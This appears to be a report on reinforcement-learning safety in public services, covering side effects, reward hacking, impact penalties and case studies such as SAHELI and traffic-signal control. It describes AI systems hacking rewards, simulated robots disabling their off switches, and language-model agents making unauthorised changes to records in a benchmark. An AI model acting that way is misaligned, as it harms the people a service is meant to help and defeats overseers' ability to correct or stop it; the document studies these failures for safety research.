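# Safety of Reinforcement-Learning Systems in Public Services: Side Effects, Harmful Learning Environments and Manipulation

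## Reinforcement learning and automated execution in public services

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system to choose actions. The system tries an action, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and over many trials shifts towards the actions that score well. Several public services have used RL. An RL system sets speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, Greece used one called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for Covid-19, and a maternal-health programme in India uses one called SAHELI to choose which mothers get a call from a health worker. Governments are now also deploying language-model agents, large language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The companies that build these models train them partly with RL.

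Reinforcement-learning systems in public services can damage things that their reward leaves out and learn bad behaviour from their surroundings, and people can manipulate them. How much harm follows depends heavily on whether a person checks a decision before it takes effect, which has little to do with learning.

### How a learned policy works

*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) lists traffic signal control among the public sector's uses of AI. As a simple example, a controller at a junction might act every ten seconds. The situation, or "state", is what the sensors report: the queue on each road, which road has the green light, and how long it has been green. The controller can either keep the green where it is or switch it. The reward is minus the number of vehicles still waiting ten seconds later, so a shorter queue scores higher. The policy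 is the rule for which action to take in each state. An engineer could write one by hand ("switch when more than eight cars are waiting at red"), but in RL a training procedure finds it.

The count of waiting vehicles is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the city's actual goal. The city wants people to get where they are going safely and without long delays, and no sensor at the junction measures that.

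Training aims at the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the next three steps, the total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Traffic varies by chance, so the value of a policy is the average of G over the many ways the day might go.

The value of γ can change whether the controller switches the lights. Switching delays traffic at first, because one stream of cars has to stop and the other has to get moving. Suppose that keeping the green leaves 10, 12 and then 14 vehicles waiting over the next three steps, while switching leaves 12, 6 and then 4. With γ at 0.9, keeping the green scores −32.1 and switching scores −20.6, so the controller should switch. With γ at 0, only the next step counts, and keeping the green scores better, at −10 against −12. The two actions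 tie when γ is about 0.24. The choice of γ looks purely technical, but it affects how long a driver on the side road waits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a cooling controller for large buildings whose designers dropped γ and added up energy use over a fixed period, because facility managers found that easier to reason about.

The controller can learn what switching does only if it sometimes switches. Exploration means taking actions to learn their results, even when another action looks better now. A common method is to choose the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. A Chinese budget hotel chain in Rawat's survey set ε at 0.1 when it let a system learn room discounts, and limited the random choice to at most one discount step from the current best. At a junction with real traffic, exploration makes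 some drivers wait longer to improve the data.

A bandit is a simple form of RL that repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result of only the option it chose. A tax office that tries out several reminder letters faces a bandit problem, because it learns whether the letter it sent brought in a payment but not how the other letters would have done with the same person. Controlling traffic lights at a junction is harder, because cars held at red now are still there ten seconds later, so each action changes the next situation. Facebook built a test for this difference into Horizon, its platform for RL. If no recorded feature of the situation both responds to the action and predicts the reward, the problem is a bandit problem, and estimating the reward of each option is enough.

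### Frozen policies, policies that keep learning, and bought models

A learned policy can reach a public service by quite different routes, and the risks differ with the route.

Engineers may train a policy in a simulator, test it, and then put it into service without further learning. They developed the Interstate 24 speed limits this way. All the exploration happens in the simulator, where a bad choice delays nobody, and the engineers have tested the exact policy that runs. The policy can still fail if the road differs from the simulator. Testing on past records instead of in a simulator can also mislead, as Rawat demonstrates with a simulated shop that must pick the best of six discounting policies from its sales records. Even when the records came from a fully randomised trial, a standard estimation method ranked the policies no better than chance (a rank correlation of −0.04 with their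 true order). The best policy was to offer no discounts, and it moved customers' expectations to levels that the trial had hardly ever produced: 75% of the situations that arose under it lay below the first percentile of those in the trial. Records from seven different past policies did cover those situations, and the correlation rose to 0.70. A city that tests a new signal policy against last year's traffic data has the same difficulty if the new policy would create traffic patterns that don't appear in that data.

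Other policies keep learning after deployment. The hotel chain updated its policy every day, Horizon retrains daily, and Alibaba retrains its stock-ordering system roughly every six weeks. Continued learning lets a system adapt to changing conditions, but it also means that the system explores on real people and that its policy changes after an auditor has approved it. Researchers writing on AIhub argued that learning from feedback over time complicates the risks, which most work on harmful machine learning had traced to faulty datasets. They proposed documentation that tracks a system's risks before and after deployment.

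When a public body buys a language model, the RL has already taken place. Rawat describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. People compared pairs of answers, OpenAI fitted a "reward model" to their preferences, and RL then adjusted the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Each round consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, so the training had the form of a bandit problem. (Developers have since extended RL to long tasks in which the model uses tools.) After release, InstructGPT answered users without receiving any reward.

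Governments mostly use models of this sort. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes their reliance on commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and on downloadable models they can run themselves, such as Meta's Llama. A ministry that buys such a model did not choose the reward and usually cannot inspect the training. It gets whatever tendencies the training produced, and with a hosted product these may change whenever the vendor releases a new version. Only 21 of the 36 countries in the survey give their agencies central support in buying AI.

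### Learning and execution are separate things

Automated execution means putting a system's output into effect without a person deciding the individual case. Learning systems often work this way. When one controls traffic signals, for example, nobody approves each green light. But automated execution and learning can each occur without the other. Fixed-time signals have changed automatically for about a century without learning, and a benefits office can program a simple formula to stop payments. A health service could also use a bandit algorithm to learn which patients respond to a reminder, and still have a nurse make every decision.

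Many arrangements fall between full automation and human decision-making. Leslie and colleagues mention systems that sort immigration applications into low, medium and high risk of fraud. The category determines how much human oversight an application receives, even if an official still signs every decision.

When something goes wrong, two questions help to separate the causes. The first is whether a hand-written rule with the same outputs would have done the same damage. If so, learning is not to blame, and retraining on better data may not fix the problem. The second is whether a competent official with time to read the file would have prevented the damage. If so, automated execution is at least part of the cause. Both answers can be yes, and faulty learning and missing review can also occur together. A faulty reward needs a new reward or a constraint on the policy, whereas missing review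 needs staff with the time and authority to reject the system's decisions.

### What sets public services apart

Nearly all the deployments that Rawat documents belong to companies, which get a signal that public bodies often lack. When a hotel guest dislikes the price and books elsewhere, the revenue that the system learns from falls. A person whom the housing office wrongly refuses has no other housing office to try. If that person gives up, the case closes, and a reward based on the number of closed cases would increase.

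Public decisions also carry legal force. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) notes in *Governing with agentic AI* that governments control access to benefits, licences, emergency services and justice. Unlike a bad video recommendation, the refusal of a trading licence can make it unlawful to open a shop, and it stands until someone overturns it. Leslie (2019) notes in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* that so many people help design, produce and run an AI system that the affected person may find no one to hold directly accountable.

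The people who depend most on the state are the most exposed to errors in its systems because they encounter them most often, and many have little money, time or legal help for an appeal. In the OECD's survey, only 8 of 36 countries had citizen feedback or complaint mechanisms for AI in government, 14 required a risk assessment before deployment and 11 audited systems afterwards. This is as much a safety problem as a fairness problem, because when nobody contests an error, the agency has no record of it, and neither the agency nor a system that learns from its records can correct it.

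### How the concern reached public administration

In public administration research, two 2019 publications examined the benefits and hazards of AI together. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector*, Wirtz, Weyerer and Geyer (2019) objected that earlier research had looked at applications and challenges only in isolation. Their overview in the *International Journal of Public Administration* covered both, with ten areas of application and four major dimensions of challenges.

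Leslie's guide, which the Alan Turing Institute published in the same year, influenced practice more directly. The institute collaborated on it with two government offices, and it became the UK Government's official public-sector guidance on AI ethics and safety. An expanded version followed between 2021 and 2023 in eight workbooks, one of which covers AI safety in transport.

Most of the guide concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. RL gets a short passage under the title "Misdirected Reinforcement Learning Behaviour", directly after a warning about attackers who tamper with training data. Leslie's point is that an RL system without enough controls around it may settle on behaviour that earns the most reward and still hurts people. The system lacks context-awareness, common sense and empathy, so it cannot recognise on its own a damaging scenario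 that its programmers failed to anticipate. And programmers cannot anticipate everything, because the world is too complex. Leslie gives four remedies:

- extensive simulation during testing, so that the team can build in constraints
- continuous inspection and monitoring
- work to make the system's decisions easier to interpret
- built-in mechanisms for human override and shutdown

The passage holds up well for systems such as signal controllers, with some qualifications. Leslie contrasts RL, which learns actively by trial and error, with supervised models that apply a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. That contrast describes training. In service, an RL policy is also a fixed mapping unless it keeps learning. The explanation from missing common sense is also dated. A language-model agent of 2026 can often accurately describe the harm an action would do, so if it takes the action anyway,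 the cause must be something other than missing common sense. The remedies suit a team that builds its own system. A ministry that buys a model can test it, monitor it and switch it off, but can rarely change its reward. Override is the only listed remedy that deals with execution, and it would be just as useful for a system that involved no learning.

### The state of use in 2026

There are still few confirmed deployments of RL. Rawat's chapter on field use excludes games, robotics and the training of language models, and concludes that in the remaining domains "field applications are rare, and few have adequate documentation". Many papers described as "real-world" report results from a simulator or historical data. Because the chapter's cases come from commerce and industry, it is a poor guide to how many public bodies use RL, but it is more useful for understanding what a working deployment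 looks like.

In the documented cases, RL usually controls one narrow part of a larger operation. The ride-hailing company DiDi assigns drivers to orders every two seconds with a conventional matching method, and RL only estimates the long-run values that the method uses. At the hotel chain, RL set only the average discount, which an ordinary optimisation program used to allocate rooms. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% in a pilot of five hotels. In live tests on a university campus and in a mixed-use building, the cooling controller saved 9% and 13% of the cooling plant's energy, and it handed control back to the existing system whenever it found no safe action. Those gains are unusually large compared with the one or two per cent that Rawat gives as the typical improvement over a well-tuned existing method.

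Language-model agents are developing differently. In September 2026, the OECD working group described a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act. A person sets an agentic system's goal and boundaries, and the system plans the steps and uses other software to carry them out. The group's members come from several governments and write in their own names, not for the OECD. They share the view that capabilities are advancing faster than the governance meant to keep such systems safe.

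Announcements about AI agents in government are more common than hard data on their use. The OECD's survey found that 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, and 64% of them used generative AI, mostly for drafting, searching and summarising. But the survey's data cover 2023 and 2024, leave out Germany and the United States, and do not count agents separately.

The United Arab Emirates has made the most ambitious commitment. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He spoke of models that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". The government will assess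 ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards.

A month later the cabinet approved training for 80,000 federal employees and a first list of services for businesses and the public. The Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* gave the target as "at least 50 per cent" of federal services and operations. TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reported on a later workshop for 600 staff, with the same two-year goal.

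These are plans, and it is not yet clear what will count towards the half. The cabinet left targets and indicators to teams inside each ministry, so they could count both an agent that drafts letters for an official and an agent that refuses a permit on its own. The April announcement includes a promise to assess performance and impact continuously during the rollout. Neither announcement describes how a resident would appeal against an agent's decision.

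## What counts as a negative side effect

A negative side effect is harm that a system does, while pursuing its reward, to something the reward does not cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) includes negative side effects among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every possible harm in advance. When a reward covers only one part of a large environment, the system has no incentive to protect the rest, so it may do major damage for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

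Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's 2021 *AI Magazine* survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, defines side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when a system operates in the open world. It attributes them to incomplete models. For example, a self-driving car taught to yield to pedestrians and obey traffic rules may still drive fast through a puddle and soak people on the pavement, because its model contains nothing that makes this undesirable.

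The survey sorts side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, whether they are certain or only probable, whether the system can observe them, and whether they stop it from finishing its task. The last two matter a great deal in public services, where a harm that the system cannot observe and that does not interrupt its work can continue for years. Saisubramanian and her co-authors exclude deliberate attacks, and they leave decision-support systems to future research because the harm there may be slow to appear. Many public systems support decisions, so the concept of a negative side effect needs some adapting to cover them.

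### A junction with no pedestrians in the reward

In a hypothetical example, a traffic signal controller whose reward is minus the delay to cars finds a new timing that gives the main road a longer green light. Each hour, the new timing saves 1,000 cars 5 seconds each but makes 300 pedestrians wait 45 seconds longer each.

The controller is working as its designers built it, and its reward improves because car delay falls by 5,000 seconds an hour. But pedestrian waiting rises by 13,500 seconds an hour, so total waiting rises by 8,500 person-seconds an hour, counting one person per car.

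The motorists' gain would equal the pedestrians' loss only if each car carried 2.7 people, or if a second of a pedestrian's time were worth 37% of a second of a motorist's. A council could argue for a ratio like that in public. The reward gives pedestrians' time no weight at all, and probably nobody at the council ever discussed this.

An engineer with the same target could have written the same timing by hand, so learning is not the root cause of the problem. But the engineer would have had to write the longer pedestrian wait into a plan, where a colleague might object to it. A training procedure can select that timing from thousands of candidates without anyone writing down the longer wait.

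### Reward hacking, errors and accepted costs

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on artint.info, distinguishes it from a side effect using the example of a delivery robot. The robot causes a side effect if it spills coffee on the carpet while hurrying to deliver, and hacks its reward if it throws all the mail in the garbage so that none remains undelivered. Similarly, suppose the detectors at a traffic junction register only the first eight cars on each road. A controller could then leave a side road on red indefinitely, because its queue would never count as more than eight cars. This would be reward hacking rather than a side effect, because the harm falls on the drivers whose delay the reward was meant to reduce.

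The line between a side effect and reward hacking is not always clear. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a hypothetical city that measures speeds only on highways, because measuring them on all its roads is too expensive, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The paper treats this as a misspecified reward open to hacking, which assumes that the city wanted less congestion everywhere. If the city only wanted fast highways, the congestion on local streets is a side effect. To tell the difference later, an agency has to write down its purpose before it chooses the measure.

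An ordinary error makes the system score badly on its own reward. If a broken detector makes the controller give an empty road a green light, car delay rises, the reward falls, and repairing the detector fixes the problem. A side effect does not lower the reward, so neither repairs nor more training will remove it. The *AI Magazine* survey uses the term more loosely and includes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street because they lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds. Under the narrower definition, this was mostly an error, since the cars were failing at their own task of reaching a destination. Their developers later added the missing information.

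Harm is different again when someone with authority has examined it and decided to accept it. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that users may keep a system with unavoidable side effects once they understand them. That works well for the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, who also lives with the scratched furniture. In a public service, the agency accepts the harm but other people suffer it. If the council publishes the pedestrian figures and votes for the new timing anyway, the 45 seconds become a policy choice for which voters can punish the council, but pedestrians wait just as long.

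### Why stronger optimisation makes omissions worse

A traffic-signal controller that tries only a few timings may avoid harming pedestrians by luck. One that tries many is much less likely to, because cars could use every second of pedestrian green, and the controller loses no reward by cutting anything the reward leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, resources are limited and people care about several attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could score higher by lowering one of these attributes slightly and using the freed resources to improve an attribute the reward includes, so the state would not be final.

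Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Sharing the resources evenly gives each attribute a score of 5, for a total of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the lowest possible score is zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The reward rises by 41%, while the total across all four attributes drops to 14.1.

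Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that whether reaching the minimum is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is. Their main theorem covers cases in which gains in one attribute cannot indefinitely make up for losses in another. In these cases, optimising any incomplete reward pushes overall value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. At the junction, a legal maximum on pedestrian waiting time would therefore limit the damage even if the reward left out pedestrians.

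Neth criticises the model for considering only rewards that drop attributes entirely. A real reward might respond to everything people care about, but in too simple a way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this critique and shows that rewards which omit nothing can fail as well. In its example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The agent values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but ranks the fourth, a collision, above them all. A weak optimiser would choose the collision some of the time, and a strong one would choose it almost always. Such a reward can pass a test that checks for 75% agreement, though the result does not show how often training would produce one.

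The best experimental evidence comes from simulators. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for tasks such as traffic control, insulin dosing and Covid policy, and varied the capability of the systems they trained on them, mainly by changing model size. With five of the rewards, performance on the true objective fell as capability increased, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed suddenly at some level of capability. One Covid reward counted public health and the economy but left out political damage. Larger models trained on it imposed restrictions earlier, when the public could see few signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but was politically damaging. With the other four rewards, the true objective did not suffer. The result depends largely on whether what the reward omits conflicts with what it counts.

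### SAHELI, where the reward was listening

ARMMAN, an Indian non-governmental organisation, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of them drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker can encourage a woman to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone, so the SAHELI system chooses whom they call each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAHELI went into service in April 2022 and served over 350,000 mothers before the project ended in summer 2025.

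SAHELI records a woman as "engaging" in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each engaging woman adds 1 to the reward, and the others add 0. A model trained on past listening records uses registration details such as age, education and income to estimate how likely each woman is to start or stop engaging, with and without a call. Researchers call this a restless bandit, because the women's behaviour changes even when nobody calls them. The system then gives each woman a priority score, the Whittle index. This is the bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally attractive, so a high score means that a call should do a lot of good. The health workers call the women with the highest scores.

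Listening improved in a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, where SAHELI's method reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by only 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. But listening is a proxy for ARMMAN's goal of healthier mothers and babies.

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) reported a first survey, which found more listening but no statistically significant change in health knowledge or behaviour. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reported a second trial, of 34,453 women who had registered in three monthly cohorts. The researchers randomly split each cohort in two. In one half, SAHELI selected 4,495 women for a call. In the other half, the researchers used the algorithm to identify 4,495 women it would have selected, but nobody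 called them. Months later, interviewers surveyed women who had given birth since the selection, without knowing which group each woman belonged to. They reached 701 women from the group selected for a call and 850 from the comparison group, and the researchers compared women with similar priority scores.

In the first two cohorts, the researchers highlighted improvements on three of 22 questions:

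| Survey answer | Not called | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The iron result misses the usual 0.05 threshold. With 22 questions, about one would pass that threshold by chance even if the calls had no effect. None of the three results passes a strict correction for the number of questions, which would require a p-value below about 0.002. The researchers interpret the third result as better knowledge of the baby's weight, but 99% of both groups said they knew the weight, and the score depended on the weight itself. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to its already high level of listening.

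The comparison is also uneven, because the called group in the survey contained only women who had picked up the health worker's call (3,469 of the 4,495), while the other group had no such filter. Women who answer these calls may well be more likely to take their tablets anyway, and matching on the priority score does not obviously correct for this. So the trial gives some reason to think that listening affected behaviour, and no sign that trying to increase it did harm.

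Any side effect of SAHELI would most likely have fallen on the women it ranked low. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training the system in a simulation. Women who had already given birth made up 13% of those selected under the older method and 2.8% under the newer one. Both methods were meant to increase listening, but the purely technical change between them shifted calls away from new mothers. ARMMAN's staff examined the selections and found no specific bias, and 94% of the women selected by either method lived below the poverty line. A woman with a low score also lost little, since she still received every message and could request a call for free.

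Under another rule in the 2024 trial of health behaviour, a woman who had answered no messages in the previous four weeks could not get a call, because her number might no longer work. The rule was a reasonable way to save health workers' time, but it meant that calls could not reach the women who had stopped responding altogether.

### The people who never complain

The same gap is much wider when a system starts from complaints. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained RL policies to sort complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings about boilers, cranes, heating and similar hazards, for example by deciding which to inspect at once and which to defer. They tested the policies on historical records and in simulation, and describe the results as "decision-support prototypes" that should advise staff. The city has not deployed them. For lifts, a rule modelled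 on the department's current practice scored better than any learned policy.

Some of the harm in these tests was an accepted trade-off. The boiler tests used a cost ratio of 26 to 1 in favour of catching defects. The better of two learned policies caught 98.7% of the defects in 167,379 test records, but it also escalated 46,438 sound boilers. The reward included a penalty for these unnecessary escalations, but it did not account for tenants who have a dangerous boiler and never complain.

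Such tenants are spread unevenly across the city. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied reports by residents of New York and Chicago. Incidents that nobody reports leave no record, so they measured how quickly duplicate reports followed the first, which indicates how readily people in an area report problems. Aldridge and colleagues cite the paper's finding that some New York neighbourhoods report the same problem three times faster than others, and that reporting is faster where residents are richer, more often college-educated and more often white.

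Aldridge and her co-authors included fairness in the reward by penalising differences between richer and poorer areas in correct escalations per complaint. One of their learned policies came close to parity across income groups but reduced throughput by 4–7%. However, this parity covers only people who complain. If a poor area has 200 hazards and a rich area has 100, but residents of each file 100 complaints, equal treatment per complaint gives the poor area half as much attention per hazard.

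They propose to correct for this by dividing by the estimated number of incidents, but their formula adjusts in the wrong direction. It sets the reporting rate equal to one minus the share of complaints that are duplicates. If two neighbourhoods each have 100 complaints, one with 50 duplicates and the other with 10, the formula puts their reporting rates at 0.5 and 0.9, and so estimates 200 incidents in the first and 111 in the second. The neighbourhood with more duplicates, where people report more eagerly, therefore gets the larger upward correction. The researchers list the correction as their highest-priority next step, so the near-parity result probably rests on raw complaint counts.

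### Compared with what, and whose loss

Missing tenants who don't complain may not be a side effect of RL, because the department already relies on complaints. Aldridge and colleagues found that its current method correctly escalates a smaller share of complaints from poorer areas, even when severity is equal. Compared with that method, a learned policy might help poorer tenants who complain and change nothing for those who don't, but it could leave the tenants who don't complain much worse off than inspecting buildings at random would.

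A general objection is that every policy has side effects. Any signal timing makes somebody wait, and calling one mother means not calling another. If all of these effects count, the term does not distinguish anything. The objection is correct that nobody can identify a negative side effect from the policy alone. Doing so also requires a standard of comparison and a decision about whose losses matter.

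Amodei and colleagues considered several standards for judging side effects. Comparing the world with its starting state would lead a system to resist all change, including changes that other people make. Comparing it with what would happen if the system did nothing is better, but doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a robot is carrying a heavy box or a traffic signal goes dark. They also suggested starting from a policy already known to be safe, and public bodies usually have one, such as last year's signal timings. Impact penalties build this sort of baseline into the reward. But any unfairness in the existing policy carries over into the baseline, as in New York.

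Amodei and his co-authors remark that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, but opinions usually differ. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) note that what benefits one party may harm another, and they give each party's welfare an adjustable weight in the reward. They also offer variants that count losses but not gains, or that consider only whoever ends up worst off. The new timing at the invented junction fails whether we add up gains and losses or count only losses. If it had delayed each pedestrian by 10 seconds instead of 45, total waiting would have fallen by 2,000 person-seconds, and the timing would have passed the first test but still failed the second. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their formulas in small grid worlds, where the experimenter sets the weights, but elected officials should set them for a city's traffic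 signals.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, counts as a side effect any change to the records that the user did not authorise, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The second figure falls to 4.1% when the deliberately ambiguous requests are excluded, because the benchmark automatically treats the goal as met on those. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

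A test based on permission suits government in one respect, because officials too may act only within their legal powers, even when going further would help. But the benchmark measures whether a system exceeds its permission, not whether it causes harm. The council at the invented junction has the right to set its own signal timings, so the controller would pass this test even if it kept 300 people an hour waiting at the kerb.

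## Penalties for changing too much

Designers who cannot list everything worth protecting can try to protect everything a little. An impact penalty takes points off the reward for changing the world more than a chosen baseline would, whether or not anyone thought of the thing that changed. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

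total reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The designer chooses a baseline state of the world, a measure d of how far the actual state departs from that baseline, and a weight λ (lambda), which sets how many points the system loses for each unit of departure. The approach is based on the assumption that people have already arranged the world roughly as they like it, so a large unplanned change will probably do more harm than good.

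A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would stop it from breaking the eggs. With a suitable penalty, the robot would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but it would not break a vase to save a few seconds.

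### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the system started, though Amodei and colleagues had warned that this would lead a system to resist all change. Krakovna's team tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while a robot crosses the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. On a scale from 0 to 1, robots with this baseline and either of the two best measures of change scored 0. A robot with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone.

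A second option is to compare the world with how it would be if the system had never acted. The customer then eats the sushi in both versions, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. In the comparison world the vase breaks, so the robot is penalized at every later step for the vase being intact. To avoid this penalty, the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

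*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has happened so far. The robot receives one penalty for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline has trouble with delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such harm, the system has to simulate what would happen if it took each option and then did nothing. That requires a model of the world, and the simulation can be misleading. For example, Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot that jumps and then does nothing cannot prepare its landing.

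### Measuring the change

One simple measure is whether the system can still get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible step then gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and her colleagues proposed, does better. For every possible state of the world, it measures how much harder that state has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, then averages the losses. Pushing a box into a corner puts every state with the box elsewhere out of reach, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box somewhere the robot can retrieve it from.

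The calculation involves every pair of states, so it is impractical except in very small environments. A junction with four roads and up to 20 waiting cars on each has 194,481 combinations of queues, and so about 38 billion pairs, without counting the states of the traffic lights.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency*, replaces the list of states with a short list of auxiliary goals. These are extra goals that the system does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. In its simplest form, the reward becomes

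R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the system could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and his co-authors also divide the sum by a scaling term so that the units of the goals do not matter. A later version divides the sum by the number of goals.

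Suppose the penalty is the plain sum of the changes in a system's ability to achieve two auxiliary goals, multiplied by a weight of 0.5. A risky action earns 5 and changes the system's ability by 0 and 6, so it scores 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. A careful action earns 4 with changes of 0 and 1, so it scores 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The system chooses the careful action. With a weight below 0.2 it would choose the risky one, and with a weight above 4 it would do nothing, assuming that doing nothing earns 0.

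The vertical bars in the formula mean that the system is penalized as much for gaining ability as for losing it. Gains are penalized because, if people are about to switch a system off, disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to disabling the switch.

### Tests in simulated worlds

Turner's team tested AUP on five small grid puzzles, each designed around one mistake. The robot had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A robot with no penalty made the first three mistakes, while the full version of AUP made none. Changing one design choice led to failures. AUP disabled the switch and blocked the pallet when it used the starting state as its baseline, put the vase back when it used the never-acted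 baseline, and disabled the switch when it penalized only losses.

The auxiliary goals were random, so they gave no information about crates or people, yet five were enough in the crate puzzle. But the robot that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, and a version that learned only from experience disabled the off switch.

Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread far. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they called side effects "a large and unsolved problem" and judged that existing penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used SafeLife to compare AUP with a standard RL algorithm that had no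 penalty. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a program generated from what the agent saw while moving at random. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and its side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which the reward ignored.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
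| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results showed that the method could work outside tiny grids, and that safety did not always reduce performance. They were also unstable. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, the reverse of the pattern in the small grids, and the researchers could not explain why. In the main comparison, they also tested each agent in the worlds it had trained in.

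### When the true objective arrives late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) offers an explanation of why keeping the ability to pursue random goals should protect what people care about. In its model, an agent starts out uncertain about the true objective, which a person later reveals. The agent then pursues that objective as well as it can. The paper proves that the best policy before the objective is revealed balances the reward the agent can expect now against its ability to achieve whichever objective turns out to be the true one.

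If the chance of learning the true objective is the same at every step, call it p, the best policy maximises the discounted total of

(1 − p) × average reward now + p × average ability to achieve the true objective later

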